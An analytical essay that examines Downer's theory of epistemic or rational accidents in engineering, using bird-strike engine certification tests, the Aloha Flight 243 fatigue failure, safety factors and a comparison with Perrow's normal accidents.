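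(H and A₁ and … and Aₙ) → O

If the predicted observation O does not occur, at least one item on the left is false, but the engineer cannot deduce which from logic alone. If a steel beam bends further than she calculated, for example, the steel may be weak, the gauge may be wrong, or the load may be heavier than labeled. If O does occur, she still cannot conclude that H is true, because a different set of beliefs might have led to the same prediction.

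Downer notes that Newton's mechanics, which physicists now know to be strictly false, would have worked as well for engineers as Einstein's until at least the middle of the twentieth century. A theory's long success therefore does not prove that it is true. But the example also poses a problem for Downer's argument, because it means that engineers can build safely on a false theory for centuries. A false belief threatens safety only if it is wrong in a way that affects the machine.

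Finitism comes from the sociologist David Bloor, who developed it from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy. People learn a word or a rule from a limited number of examples, and Bloor argues that those examples never fully determine how to apply it to the next case. Somebody has to judge whether the new case is similar enough. Downer gives an engineering example in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, although he doesn't call it finitism there. A regulator can demand more scrutiny for a "new" aircraft than for a "light modification" of an old one, but cannot write a perfect definition of a light modification. Two engineers could accept the same rule and the same past decisions and still disagree about whether adding a larger engine is a light modification.

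Downer uses the word more loosely. In 2010 he applied it to the view that neither logic nor experiment can completely determine any fact. In 2019 he traced it to the contrast between the finite number of factors in a test and the potentially infinite number outside it. Both claims are compatible with Bloor's account of how words and rules work, but neither depends on it.

Collins contributed the experimenter's regress, which he developed from a dispute among physicists about whether one of them had detected gravitational waves. They couldn't tell whether a detector worked without knowing the right answer, and they couldn't find the right answer without a detector that worked. An airline would face a similar problem if it tried a new crack detector on an old fuselage and found nothing, because either the metal could be sound or the detector could be faulty. But the airline could check by cutting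 the joint open and looking at it under a microscope. The regress is therefore a serious obstacle only when people have no separate way to check the answer, such as when they want to know how a new machine will behave after twenty years.

Trevor Pinch, who worked with Collins, applied these ideas to the testing of technology. He observed that a test result is evidence about a machine in use only if the test is similar enough to that use, and that people have to judge whether it is. In his words, tests bring engineers "closer to the real world, but not all the way". The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found senior people who doubted that tests of American nuclear missiles were similar enough to wartime use. The missiles had hit their targets in test launches, but the tests could not reproduce wartime conditions.

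### The bird-strike test

Downer's most detailed example is the test in which engineers fire dead birds into a running jet engine. He studied it in a 2007 paper, *When the Chick Hits the Fan*, and reused the title for a chapter of *Rational Accidents*. A shorter account, *Epistemological Chicken*, has two versions, one from January 2009 and one published in *Cabinet* magazine that summer.

Bird strikes have brought down airliners. In 1960 an Eastern Airlines flight struck a flock of starlings as it left Boston and crashed into the water, killing 62 people. In January 2009 US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, took Canada geese into both engines soon after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York. According to the Aerospace Industries Association's *AIA Bird Ingestion Working Group Report* (2025), both engines lost significant power and the aircraft ditched in the Hudson River, but nobody died.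 Manufacturers cannot solve the problem by putting a grille over the engine, because one strong enough to stop a bird would also block the airflow and might break off into the blades.

To get a new engine design certified, a manufacturer therefore has to show the FAA that it can survive birds. Engineers mount the engine on an outdoor stand, run it up to full climbing power, and fire the birds into it with a compressed-air cannon. Downer gives these requirements as of early 2009:

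| What the engineers fire | When the engine fails the test |
|---|---|
| One bird of 4 pounds, or 8 pounds for very large engines | It breaks up, catches fire, throws blade fragments through its casing, or will not shut down |
| Eight birds of 1.5 pounds, in quick succession | Any of the above, or it loses more than 25 percent of its power, or it stops working within five minutes |
| Sixteen birds of 3 ounces, in quick succession | The same as for the 1.5-pound birds |

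Actual tests vary with the engine. The Los Angeles Times' *Making Sure Engines Win in Aerial Battles With Birds* reports that Pratt & Whitney fired an 8-pound turkey and four 2.5-pound ducks into one of its large engines. It also reports that experts consider firing carefully weighed dead birds into running engines the "one perfect way" to test for bird strikes. Downer argues, in effect, that no bird-strike test is perfect.

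Even interpreting the result can require judgement. If an engine fails after two birds hit the same fan blade, the FAA may regard this as unrepresentative and allow another attempt. An engine that survives may also have to repeat the test if the birds missed the designated points. This is Duhem's problem in practice, because officials have to decide whether a bad result counts against the engine or against the test.

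Critics question whether the tests use enough birds. One airliner left 430 dead starlings on a runway at Dallas, and another left more than 200 dead gulls at Daytona Beach, far more than the sixteen birds in a test volley. Critics also doubt that birds arriving one after another are much like a flock.

The size of the birds is also in dispute. The FAA specifies their mass but not their species, and engineers often use chickens because they are cheap and easy to get. In 2004, after a great-crested cormorant badly damaged an American Airlines engine, the airline's spokesperson blamed the bird's build, saying it was meatier and had more bones than a "looser, watery bird". This explanation is plausible, because engineers have found that small changes in a bird's volume or density alter what they call its slice mass, which can significantly affect the engine.

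Downer also wrote in 2009 that the tests did not use volleys of large birds, although geese, swans and storks fly in flocks. He should have qualified this. The FAA (2013) says in a Federal Register notice that it added requirements for flocking birds heavier than 2.5 pounds in October 2007, because the existing ones did not specifically address such birds. Discover's *It's a Bird, It's a Plane, Now It's Just a Plane* also describes a test in which General Electric fired four geese together into an engine for the Boeing 787 without breaking any front fan blades. The new requirements came too late for the engines on Flight 1549, which were an older design.

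The FAA and the pilots' union also disagreed about speed. The cannon fires birds at 200 knots, roughly the speed of an airliner at takeoff and landing, but aircraft may fly at 250 knots below 10,000 feet, and sometimes faster. Faster tests are technically possible, since the US Air Force has a cannon that can fire a four-pound bird at over a thousand miles per hour. The FAA said that a test at 250 knots would be easier, even though the bird would have about 56 percent more kinetic energy, because 200 knots was more likely to produce the highest stress at the blade's most vulnerable point. The Air Line Pilots Association called this an unproven assumption.

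Downer says that the FAA prefers test birds to be freshly killed. A partly frozen bird may contain hard pieces of ice, and one left to thaw for too long may dry out. But the geese in General Electric's test had been frozen and thawed, so this cannot be a strict rule. Critics also question the condition of the engine, which is excellent on the test stand but may be much worse after years on a wing.

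These disputes arise from a trade-off between making a test repeatable and making it realistic. Releasing several hundred starlings in front of an engine would more closely resemble an encounter with a real flock, but no two releases would be the same, so a manufacturer could not tell whether one engine had done better than another because of its blades or because of luck. Engineers have also designed artificial birds that are identical every time. These may not represent real birds well, but a real chicken also represents only birds that are sufficiently like it. Tighter control makes a test's result easier to interpret, but engineers then have to assume more about what the result means for an engine in flight.

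I don't think the example proves as much as Downer wants it to. Nearly all the disputes are about factors that everyone involved already knew about. People knew that geese were heavy and flew in flocks, and Downer himself says that no efficient engine could be immune to flocks of large birds, so a rare forced landing is probably acceptable if it keeps flights cheap. On that account, Flight 1549 lost its engines to a risk that regulators had knowingly left in place, so the loss did not reveal a hidden mistake about engines.

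Downer also says that both sides in the dispute about speed relied on assumptions that were untested "and untestable". But engineers could fire similar birds into similar engines at 200 and 250 knots and measure the stress on the blades. This would be expensive, and someone could still ask whether other birds and engines would behave the same way, but it would be strange to call the question untestable. After the Hudson accident, industry representatives and regulators reviewed bird strikes worldwide from 2000 to 2009 to re-evaluate the requirements, so they evidently thought they could use evidence to judge whether their test was a good one.

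The example shows that passing a certification test means less than the word "passed" suggests, because people have to decide what the test should represent, and they can make each of those decisions sensibly and still be wrong.

### Whether ordinary fallibilism would be enough

Fallibilism is the view that any belief might be wrong, however good the evidence for it. It is much less controversial than finitism. A fallibilist can hold that a panel's strength is a plain fact, that measurement is the right way to discover it, and that the engineer who measured it may still be wrong.

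Downer needs to show that more care would sometimes not have helped. The fallibility of all beliefs doesn't establish this, since every belief could be fallible even if engineers would catch every dangerous error by testing a bit harder. He therefore also needs the problem of relevance, which explains how a false belief can survive careful testing when the same belief has guided the choice of tests.

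Downer can make this point with only Duhem's modest observation that tests depend on background assumptions. He does not need Bloor's theory of words and rules, or Quine's more extreme claim that people can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, if they change enough of their other beliefs. An engineer could say that the roof of an airliner had not really come off and that everyone on board was mistaken, but this possibility has nothing to do with safety.

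Finitism is more useful for explaining why a regulator cannot solve the problem with better rules. If the FAA required every test to be "representative", somebody would still have to decide what that meant for a new type of engine, and no list of earlier decisions could settle it completely. This is a good reason not to expect too much from procedures, though an engineer might well agree without knowing anything about Wittgenstein.

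### The charge of relativism

Bloor wanted sociologists to explain true and false beliefs in the same way. In *Here and Everywhere*, a review of the field, Shapin (1995) says earlier sociologists of knowledge had asked how far social factors might influence what people think. Bloor went further by asking for a sociology of scientific knowledge itself, including the parts everybody accepts. Downer adapts the idea to aviation, saying we must understand aircraft that fall in the same way as those that soar.

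This can easily sound like relativism, particularly the claim that one belief is as good as another. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist who works on system safety, calls this the "everything is equal" form of relativism and associates it with critics who would judge science and literature by similar criteria. If Downer held this view, an airline could dismiss an inspector's report of a crack in the fuselage as just one perspective.

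Downer says in a footnote that there are truths about the world, but that people have no direct access to them because their perceptions, theories and preconceptions always come in between. He also says that "not all knowledge-claims are equal". The best engineering knowledge may be uncertain, but it does not follow that anything else is better, or even as good.

The first of these replies does not help him much, because nobody can observe anything without relying on assumptions. An inspector who looks at a crack through a magnifying glass relies on assumptions about light and lenses, yet she can be practically certain that the crack is there. She needs to know whether her method is likely to miss something important.

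Downer's second reply is right, but he says very little about what makes one claim better than another, and refers the reader to Bloor and to Collins and Pinch. *Cutting-Edge Equivocation* argues that a similar attempt to combine pluralism with the view that "not all stories are equally good" risks pursuing conflicting aims. Downer is open to the same criticism when he writes that nothing need distinguish a failing technology from a working one, and then says that some claims are better than others.

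Downer can avoid the contradiction by separating what is true from what the evidence supports at a given time. A false belief can have as much evidence as a true one, and people may be unable to tell them apart before an accident. But some beliefs still have better evidence than others. Boeing based its belief that fatigue cracks grow slowly on laboratory work and decades of experience with aluminium aircraft, while a passenger's guess would have had no such evidence.

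Downer's theory is incompatible with the relativism that critics might suspect him of. He wants to distinguish accidents caused by engineers' well-founded but false beliefs from other accidents. If all beliefs were equally good, he could not do this, because a well-founded mistake would be no different from a careless one.

### Whether the argument proves too much

Another difficulty is that the problem of relevance applies to everything. Nobody has tested a kettle in every possible kitchen, for example. If the argument is a reason to doubt every machine equally, it is no particular reason to worry about a reactor. It would also undermine accident investigations, which rely on tests and theories too. Downer needs those investigations to say that a belief was false.

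Downer can answer this by treating the gap between tests and the world as a matter of degree. People have long used kettles in all sorts of conditions, and a new kettle is much like the old ones. They are much more likely to have missed an important factor in a machine made of a new material, which has to work for decades in conditions that no laboratory can reproduce.

In the January 2009 version of *Epistemological Chicken*, Downer suggests that people cannot really know a complex machine until they have used it for a long time. In the summer version, he suggests that they cannot really know it even then. The summer wording is true if knowing something means being completely certain of it, but it would then be equally true of simple machines such as kettles. The January wording is more useful because it implies that experience can supply evidence that tests cannot. Downer's article on the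 Boeing door plug is closer to the January version, since he says there that aircraft engineers calculated and measured everything they realistically could, then gradually reduced the remaining uncertainty by studying failures.

The rest of his argument therefore needs a premise between fallibilism and finitism, namely that engineers can have good reasons to think a design is safe when it is unsafe because of some factor that nobody yet has good reason to include in a test. This possibility can be serious for a new type of aircraft but negligible for a kettle. Philosophy can show that it exists, but how often such cases occur, and with which machines, depends on what engineers knew in particular cases and could reasonably have found out.

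## What an epistemic accident is, and whether such accidents must exist

In 2010 Downer defined epistemic accidents as those that occur "because a technological assumption proves to be erroneous", even though people had reasonable and logical grounds for it beforehand. Under this definition, somebody responsible for the technology must have assumed something false about it, with good grounds at the time, and the false assumption must have helped to cause the accident.

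The assumption can be one that engineers took for granted and never stated, since Downer described it in 2019 as "implicit" in a system's design. For example, according to *When Failure is an Option* (Downer 2009), nobody in the aviation industry had considered before 1982 that volcanic ash might stop all the engines of a large airliner. Since the thought had never occurred to engineers, it is odd to ask what grounds they had for it, but it makes sense to ask whether they had good grounds for their belief that a Boeing 747 would not lose all four engines on one flight.

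Because the mistaken belief behind an epistemic accident only has to have been reasonable beforehand, two accidents with the same physical cause may need different labels. Downer says it would not be an epistemic accident if a modified bacterium ruined the world's soils because regulators had failed to test its effects on soil organisms, since the *Klebsiella* experiments had already exposed that mistake. A repeat can still qualify if nobody yet knows what caused the first accident. For example, metal fatigue destroyed two de Havilland Comet airliners within a few months in 1954, and the second broke up before investigators had found out why the first did.

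A false belief makes an accident epistemic only if it contributed to the accident. In an article for Risk & Regulation's *Special Issue on Close Calls, Near Misses and Early Warnings* (2010), Downer mentions Aeroflot Flight 593, an Airbus that dived into the ground in Siberia in 1994 while the pilot was trying to get his 15-year-old son out of the pilot's seat. If Airbus's engineers had also been wrong about how the wings would age, that error would not have contributed to the crash.

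Most accidents have several causes, and Downer allows for this when he suggests that Fukushima was an epistemic accident "at least in part". Poor inspections and a false belief about fatigue both contributed to the Aloha accident. Asking to what extent an accident was epistemic is often more useful than asking whether it was.

### What the definition leaves out

Negligence can also involve a false belief. In the same issue of Risk & Regulation, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins describes the explosion at BP's Texas City oil refinery in March 2005, which killed 15 people and injured nearly 200. Operators overfilled a column, petrol escaped from the top of a tower, and the vapour exploded. The same tower had released vapour clouds six times in the previous ten years, and BP had not fitted the automatic cutouts that were recognized best practice. Its chief executive assumed that the rate of worker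 injuries was an adequate measure of safety at the site. That assumption was false, because injury figures mostly reflect slips, trips and falls, and it helped make managers complacent about explosions. But the industry had already learned this from several inquiries into earlier accidents, so BP lacked good grounds for the belief.

Downer makes the same distinction in his article on the Boeing 737 MAX that lost a door plug after leaving Portland, Oregon, in January 2024. He says that if missing bolts were the cause, the failure was avoidable, because securing bolts properly is one of the easiest parts of making an aircraft reliable.

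The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the phrase "normalization of deviance" in her 1996 book on the Challenger disaster. She argued that NASA's engineers noticed unexpected behaviour in the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, and gradually came to accept it. Downer argues that sometimes nobody could have identified a deviation. Every working machine departs from its designers' predictions in small ways, and before an accident the departure that matters may look just like the rest. *Probative Blindness* explains that theories of organizational accidents assume that prevention depends on people shifting early enough from believing a situation is safe to believing it is unsafe. In an epistemic accident, the evidence people have beforehand does not justify that shift.

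The two ideas can provide competing explanations of the same event. In 2019 Downer suggested that Vaughan's own evidence might support a different reading of Challenger, in which the engineers could not have known in advance what counted as deviance. To decide between the readings, an investigator would have to ask what grounds the engineers had for accepting what they saw. Showing that they had got used to it would not be enough, because people also get used to things that are harmless.

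Epistemic accidents also differ from accidents caused by known gaps in knowledge. Perrow discusses processes that engineers know they do not fully understand, such as chemical reactions in rockets and nuclear reactions in power plants. Downer is concerned with systems that engineers think they do understand, but his main example blurs this distinction. If experts on metal fatigue regarded their own calculations for real aircraft as informed guesses, they knew they might be wrong about the 737, which sounds like a known gap. Downer could answer that knowing a theory is rough is different from knowing where it will fail. This is true, but people who know a theory is rough also have less reason to rely on it heavily, which weakens the claim that they had good grounds for doing so.

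Risk analysts use "epistemic uncertainty" for something narrower, and contrast it with aleatory uncertainty, which is due to chance. An analyst who knows that a valve sticks once in every thousand uses still cannot say whether it will stick today, and that uncertainty is aleatory. If she has tested only a few valves, she may think the true rate is anywhere between one in 500 and one in 5,000. That spread is epistemic, because more tests would narrow it, and she can include it in her calculations. An epistemic accident is more likely to come from something she left out, such as a kind of moisture that makes all the valves stick at once.

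In *Safe Design* (2006), the Swedish philosopher of technology Sven Ove Hansson notes that decision theorists speak of "risk" when people know the probabilities, as at a roulette table, and of "uncertainty" when they don't. Uncertainty includes cases in which people don't even know the possible outcomes. In these terms, an epistemic accident can happen when engineers think they are dealing with risk but are actually dealing with uncertainty.

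### The argument and its gap

Downer says that his thesis does not depend on Aloha. In both 2010 and 2019 he argues for it in general terms, as follows:

1. Some accidents result from false beliefs about how a system works.
2. Even the most rigorous and well-founded beliefs about a system are uncertain.
3. Therefore, epistemic accidents must exist.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises, although few people would dispute the first and the limits of testing support the second. The false beliefs that caused accidents might all have been formed carelessly, and the well-founded beliefs, though uncertain, might all have been true or harmless.

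Both of Downer's premises can be true in a world with no epistemic accidents. In one such world, people hold only two beliefs about engineering. A mechanic believes, without checking, that some bolts are tight, but they are loose and an aircraft crashes. An engineer who has tested a beam thoroughly believes that it is strong enough, and she is right, though she cannot be certain.

The gap is easier to see in logical notation. Let F mean that a belief b is false, C that it causes an accident, G that it is well founded, and ◇ that something is possible:

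- Premise 1: ∃b (Fb ∧ Cb)
- Premise 2: ∀b (Gb → ◇Fb)
- Conclusion: ∃b (Gb ∧ Fb ∧ Cb)

Nothing in the premises guarantees that any single belief has all three properties in the conclusion.

In Risk & Regulation, Downer argues that if some accidents result from false beliefs and nobody can be certain of their beliefs, then "some accidents are unavoidable". This version has a similar gap. The mechanic could not have been absolutely certain about the bolts even after checking them with a wrench, but the check would have prevented the crash.

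Downer therefore needs the empirical premise that some of engineers' well-grounded beliefs were false, went uncorrected and caused accidents. He comes close to supplying it in 2019, when he says that investigators "routinely" find reasonable but mistaken assumptions among the causes of accidents. In the article on the door plug, he goes further, saying that when a jetliner fails because of its manufacturer, the failure is almost always a rational accident, his later name for an epistemic one. He gives no figures there, but someone could check both claims against accident reports.

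One good case would prove that epistemic accidents exist, but the empirical premise would then establish the conclusion without the two original premises. Those premises still help to explain why such accidents have happened and why engineers should not expect to eliminate them by taking more care. Downer is right that his thesis would survive if Aloha turned out not to be an epistemic accident, but it would be in much more trouble if the same were true of every other example.

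Downer might instead mean "must" as a prediction. Suppose engineers rely on n well-founded beliefs about a technology, and each has a probability p of being false, escaping detection and causing an accident. If the beliefs are independent of one another, the chance of at least one epistemic accident is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Some invented figures show how much depends on p:

| Value of p | 10,000 beliefs | 1,000,000 beliefs |
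|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5 percent | Over 99.9 percent |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001 percent | 0.1 percent |

Complex machines depend on a great many beliefs, so an accident is close to inevitable if the chance of a well-founded belief failing is one in 100,000, but quite unlikely if it is one in a billion. Nobody can estimate that chance from philosophy alone, so people have to look at how often well-founded beliefs have failed in practice.

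The history of metal fatigue suggests that p is not always tiny. According to Downer, engineers were researching fatigue by 1849 and had carefully documented how various alloys failed by the 1870s. Fatigue still surprised the Comet's designers some eighty years later. But fatigue is one of the most troublesome subjects in engineering, so an estimate of p based on it would be too high for most of the beliefs that go into an aircraft.

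### What "unavoidable" can mean

Downer calls epistemic accidents unpredictable and unavoidable. In the strictest sense, an accident is unavoidable if nobody could have discovered the error beforehand, even with unlimited time, money and intelligence. Hardly any engineering accident is unavoidable in this sense. Downer describes, for example, the tests that would have shown how 737s age. Engineers would have had to run them for decades, on hundreds or thousands of aircraft, with every possible combination of climate and manufacturing fault, but with unlimited resources they could have done so before the 737 carried passengers.

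An accident might instead be unavoidable given the knowledge and instruments of the time. Downer reports that modern inspection techniques can find cracks as small as 0.04 inches. Fatigue begins well before a crack reaches that size, and inspectors have no practical way to tell whether a crack will start tomorrow or in 20 years. An airline could not solve this problem by supervising its inspectors more closely.

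But "the knowledge of the time" could mean what the designers knew, what any specialist knew, or what someone could have worked out by combining different people's knowledge. At least one FAA specialist was already lecturing on multiple site damage, so the Aloha accident looks much less avoidable if only the designers' knowledge counts. Fukushima raises a related difficulty. Downer says that the plant's flood defences reflected the best seismology available when engineers designed it, but concedes that they may not have reflected the best available in 2011. If operators have a duty to keep up with the science, the case for calling the accident epistemic is weaker.

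Sometimes people could have discovered the error, but only through tests or delays that nobody would accept. Downer calls the ideal test of the 737 "clearly impractical", and says that if people refused to fly until they had settled every fact and disagreement, they would never fly. That is a good reason not to demand perfect knowledge of airliners, but a society could still avoid these accidents by waiting longer, using a technology less or not building it. Whether those sacrifices are too great depends on how bad the accident might be.

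Epistemic accidents may be unavoidable as a class even if each one could have been avoided. An author may have checked every statement in her book and believe each one, yet also believe that the book contains a mistake somewhere. Philosophers call this the preface paradox. An engineer can likewise have good grounds for every assumption in a design, and good grounds for expecting that at least one of them is false. For each epistemic accident in history, there may have been a practical test that would have prevented it, but that does not mean anyone could have run all of those tests or known which ones to choose.

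With the empirical premise added, Downer has a good argument that epistemic accidents are unavoidable as a class. The argument does not show that any particular accident was unavoidable, though Downer says the Aloha accident was. People can also prevent an accident they did not foresee, and competent inspections might have prevented the one at Aloha.

### Protection against errors nobody has found

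Engineers have long guarded against unknown mistakes. A bridge with a safety factor of two should be able to carry twice the largest load its designers expect. Hansson lists five things that safety factors are meant to compensate for: higher loads than expected, worse materials, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. The last three are mistakes in engineers' theories or in how they apply them, so they closely resemble the mistakes that interest Downer. Hansson doubts that engineers could deal with these three by adjusting their calculations, because it is hard to see how a calculation could accurately correct for the possibility that it is wrong.

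Hansson gives the example of a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A risk analysis shows that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they are expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer should include them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong, and the result would then be disastrous. He finds similar reasoning in Sweden's plans for nuclear waste, which surround a copper canister with clay and put both in deep rock. If the canister fails for a reason nobody thought of, the clay may still hold the waste.

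In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) list 24 safety principles and divide them into inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of containing it. A builder who uses fireproof materials does not have to be right about how hot the building will get. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson argue that engineers should treat risk calculations and safety factors as complementary, because uncertainties limit what the calculations can do.

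This is a serious objection to Downer because it accepts that engineers will always have false beliefs but denies that those beliefs must cause accidents. If strong enough barriers contained the effects of every undiscovered mistake, there would be no epistemic accidents.

Downer can reply that barriers also depend on beliefs, since somebody has to decide how large a safety factor should be. A part with a safety factor of two will survive an unknown process that removes 40 percent of its strength, but not one that removes 60 percent. Engineers cannot choose a factor large enough for every unknown process, and on an aircraft, extra strength usually means extra weight.

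The crucial belief about backup systems is that they will not all fail for the same reason. Downer explains that if each of two systems has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing over some period, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in 100 million. But if there is also a one-in-a-million chance of an event that disables both, the chance of losing both is slightly over one in a million, about a hundred times higher than the engineers calculated.

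He gives several examples of backups that failed together. In June 1982 a British Airways 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. The industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three of its hydraulic systems. In June 1996 the guidance computer of the first Ariane 5 rocket shut down when its software produced a number too large for it to handle. Control passed to an identical backup computer, which shut down a few milliseconds later for the same reason.

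Adding barriers can also make a system harder to understand. The psychologist James Reason observed that elaborate defences now largely protect many hazardous technologies against single failures, but also make these systems opaque. Adding a barrier against one unknown error may therefore introduce another.

The 747 nevertheless gives Hansson some support. Its crew restarted the engines after descending out of the ash, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The aircraft had been flying at 37,000 feet, which gave them time to do this and so protected the passengers from a danger nobody had imagined. Barriers can therefore make epistemic accidents less common, even if engineers cannot say by how much or be sure of preventing them all.

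Hansson's ship also reveals a weakness in Downer's definition. Even if a company has good grounds for believing that its ship is unsinkable, that does not justify leaving out the lifeboats. Downer opens his 2019 chapter with a remark by Philip Franklin, vice president of the line that owned the Titanic, that he had thought the ship unsinkable on "the best expert advice available". The Titanic had lifeboats for only about half the people on board. If Franklin's experts had good grounds for their advice, the deaths would seem to meet Downer's three conditions, yet the shortage of lifeboats was plainly avoidable. The definition should therefore also require that people took reasonable precautions in case they were wrong.

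### Who decides what counts as good grounds

An accident counts as epistemic only if there were good grounds for the mistaken belief behind it, and Downer has described those grounds in different ways. In 2010 he wrote of "reasonable and logical reasons", in 2019 of "logically consistent grounds", and in the article on the door plug he wrote of "rationally-held" beliefs. Beliefs can be consistent and still foolish, so the 2019 wording, taken literally, would cover far more accidents than the others.

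He also does not say who should judge. Engineers usually judge one another by the standards of their profession, but a whole profession can be complacent. An investigator who already knows how the accident happened may think the error was more obvious than it was.

This makes the label easy to defend. An accident with no warnings counts as unforeseeable, and if a critic finds many warnings, Downer can say that they only look like warnings in hindsight. Since he does not rest the principle on any particular example, no single accident could count against it.

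Part of this is harmless, because the claim that epistemic accidents exist can survive losing one example. Downer also excludes some accidents, so the label does not fit everything. He attributes the 737 MAX disasters, for instance, to "avoidable design shortcomings". But he does not explain in that article how he can tell that these errors were avoidable while Boeing's earlier mistake about fatigue was not. Without such a test, two people could agree on all the facts of an accident and still be unable to settle whether it was epistemic.

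Investigators could reduce the problem by relying on evidence from before the accident. They could ask whether anybody had proposed a test that would have exposed the error, and why others rejected it. They could check whether competitors with similar information had acted differently, as other manufacturers did when they included the fuselage skin in their extra inspections. They could also give the original test results to engineers who do not know what happened next and ask what they conclude. These checks would not define "good grounds" exactly, but courts decide whether people took reasonable care without an exact definition of the term.

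### Blame

If some accidents happen without any culpable error, a company might call its own accident epistemic to escape responsibility. Downer says that disasters always create a demand for somebody to blame, and that he can easily imagine people invoking his idea to deny that they were at fault. He maintains that many accidents do involve culpable errors, but that some are less blameworthy than they look. He admits that it will be very difficult to tell which accidents these are, and offers no simple rule.

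Downer offers two comparisons. When scientists overturn an accepted idea about cancer, nobody investigates or punishes the researchers who believed it, so people already accept that someone can be wrong without being to blame. Perrow's theory also implies that some accidents are nobody's fault, yet people still blame one another for accidents much as they did before.

The comparison with scientists is only partly convincing. A researcher who publishes a mistaken idea usually expects others to test it before anyone's life depends on it, whereas passengers' lives depend on an aircraft manufacturer's beliefs every day. It seems fair to expect more caution from the manufacturer, including precautions against its own mistakes. The comparison with Perrow shows that his theory has not ended blame, but it doesn't rule out that companies sometimes misuse his theory or would misuse Downer's.

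Blaming people too readily is also a risk. In his editorial for Risk & Regulation, Michael Power, a professor of accounting, says that people tend to assign blame in retrospect when somebody appears to have ignored a warning. If every false belief counts as negligence, engineers who made a reasonable mistake will have a strong motive to hide it, and others may not learn of it in time.

A reasonable compromise would require those who relied on the belief to show, with documents from before the accident, why they held it and what precautions they took in case it was false. BP could not have done this at Texas City. Boeing could have produced its fatigue tests for the 737, but it would also have had to explain why it left the skin out of its extra inspections when it knew that many of the joints were badly bonded.

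A mistake about a machine can be blameless without excusing everyone involved in the decision to build it. Downer chose the name "rational accident" partly because he thinks it is rational to expect such accidents. If he is right, officials who approve a dangerous technology can know that some belief about it might prove false, even though they cannot know which. Downer complains that governments have acted as if they could rule out catastrophic reactor accidents entirely. An official who did that could not later defend herself by saying that nobody had foreseen the particular fault.

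## How epistemic accidents differ from normal accidents

Downer accepts that normal accidents exist, so he has to show that epistemic accidents are a separate kind. In 2010 he compared the two on five points:

| | Normal accidents | Epistemic accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone foresee them? | No | No |
| Where are they more likely? | In complex, tightly coupled systems | In highly innovative systems |
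| Are they likely to recur? | No | Yes |
| Do they challenge design paradigms? | Rarely | Yes |
| Do engineers learn much from them? | No | Yes |

Design paradigms, a term that Downer takes from the engineer Henry Petroski, are the shared theories and assumptions through which engineers judge a design.

In the table's column on normal accidents, the entries on recurrence, design paradigms and learning are Downer's inferences. Perrow argued at length that normal accidents are inevitable and that complexity and tight coupling make them likely, but Downer acknowledges that Perrow was less explicit about these other three properties. Downer infers them from the idea that a normal accident is a chance combination of trivial faults. If real normal accidents are less random than that, they differ less from epistemic accidents than they appear to in the table.

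### Two reasons why nobody foresees them

Even if an engineer knew exactly how every valve, pipe and gauge in a reactor would behave, including how often each would fail, she could not work through the billions of ways in which they might fail together, so the plant could still have a normal accident. Another engineer might be able to trace every possible combination of faults in an aircraft, but wrongly believe that cracks in its skin always grow slowly. She would reason correctly from this belief and still approve a dangerous design, which could lead to an epistemic accident. Removing one kind of ignorance would leave the other, which is the best reason to think that Downer has identified something that Perrow's theory does not cover.

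Perrow counted poorly understood processes, such as nuclear reactions, among the sources of complexity. Downer argues that these are "known unknowns" and that Perrow misses the "unknown unknowns in every technical system".

This answer is right about nuclear reactions, but it does not distinguish the two kinds of accident, because the combination of faults at Three Mile Island was also an unknown unknown to the people in the control room. Before a normal accident, people don't know how parts that they understand will combine, whereas before an epistemic accident they are wrong about how something behaves, even on its own.

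Engineers could have prevented a particular accident of either kind if they had known where to spend their money. Downer remarks that a near-perfect safety valve costing ten million dollars would have stopped the sequence at Three Mile Island, but that engineers could not build every component to that standard. Boeing could likewise have spent years testing badly bonded joints, but it could not have tested every assumption in the 737 as thoroughly.

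*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, a critique from the field of system safety, grants that Perrow recognized the difficulties engineers face but calls his theory "unnecessarily pessimistic" about dealing with them. The criticism is partly right, because engineers can protect a plant against combinations of faults they have never listed. A steam generator that takes thirty minutes to boil dry, instead of two or three, gives operators more time to respond whatever has gone wrong. Perrow would agree, since he recommends loosening the coupling of dangerous systems. But extra time is less useful when engineers are wrong about a part that fails all at once, as the roof of Flight 243 did. Such a part needs spare strength, and engineers have to guess how much.

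### Complexity and innovation

Perrow's two properties are poor predictors of where false beliefs are likely. Downer's example is an aircraft panel made of a new composite material. The panel has few interacting parts and is not tightly coupled in itself, so Perrow's grid gives no reason to worry about it. But engineers cannot apply their decades of research and experience with aluminium panels to the new one. Downer concludes that epistemic accidents become more likely as a technology moves further from established theory and experience. He points out that Perrow, by contrast, listed the aviation industry's "use of exotic new materials" among the things that make modern aircraft safer.

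They could both be right. A new material may be stronger than the old one on average and still fail in a way nobody has seen before. An airline could then have fewer accidents overall, but a larger share of them would come from false beliefs.

Downer admits that innovativeness is a difficult criterion to use because there are few if any objective ways to measure it. He replies that risk is also ambiguous, and governments use it all the time. The comparison only partly helps him, because analysts can check some estimates of risk against later deaths, while there is no agreed way to measure how innovative an aircraft was.

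The aircraft in Downer's main example, Flight 243, was nineteen years old and made of aluminium, so it was hardly innovative in the ordinary sense. Downer says the accident shows how experience can reveal surprises even in a familiar material. But the aircraft was also one of the longest-serving 737s in operation, and a machine can age beyond engineers' experience. Engineers had plenty of experience with aluminium, but much less with a badly bonded joint after 89,680 flights in salty air.

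That makes the idea more useful but also easier to misuse, because after any accident an analyst could find some way in which the machine was new. To avoid this, analysts would have to measure novelty beforehand, for instance by counting how many flights similar aircraft had already made in similar conditions. If Downer is right, accidents from false beliefs should be more frequent where there have been few such flights.

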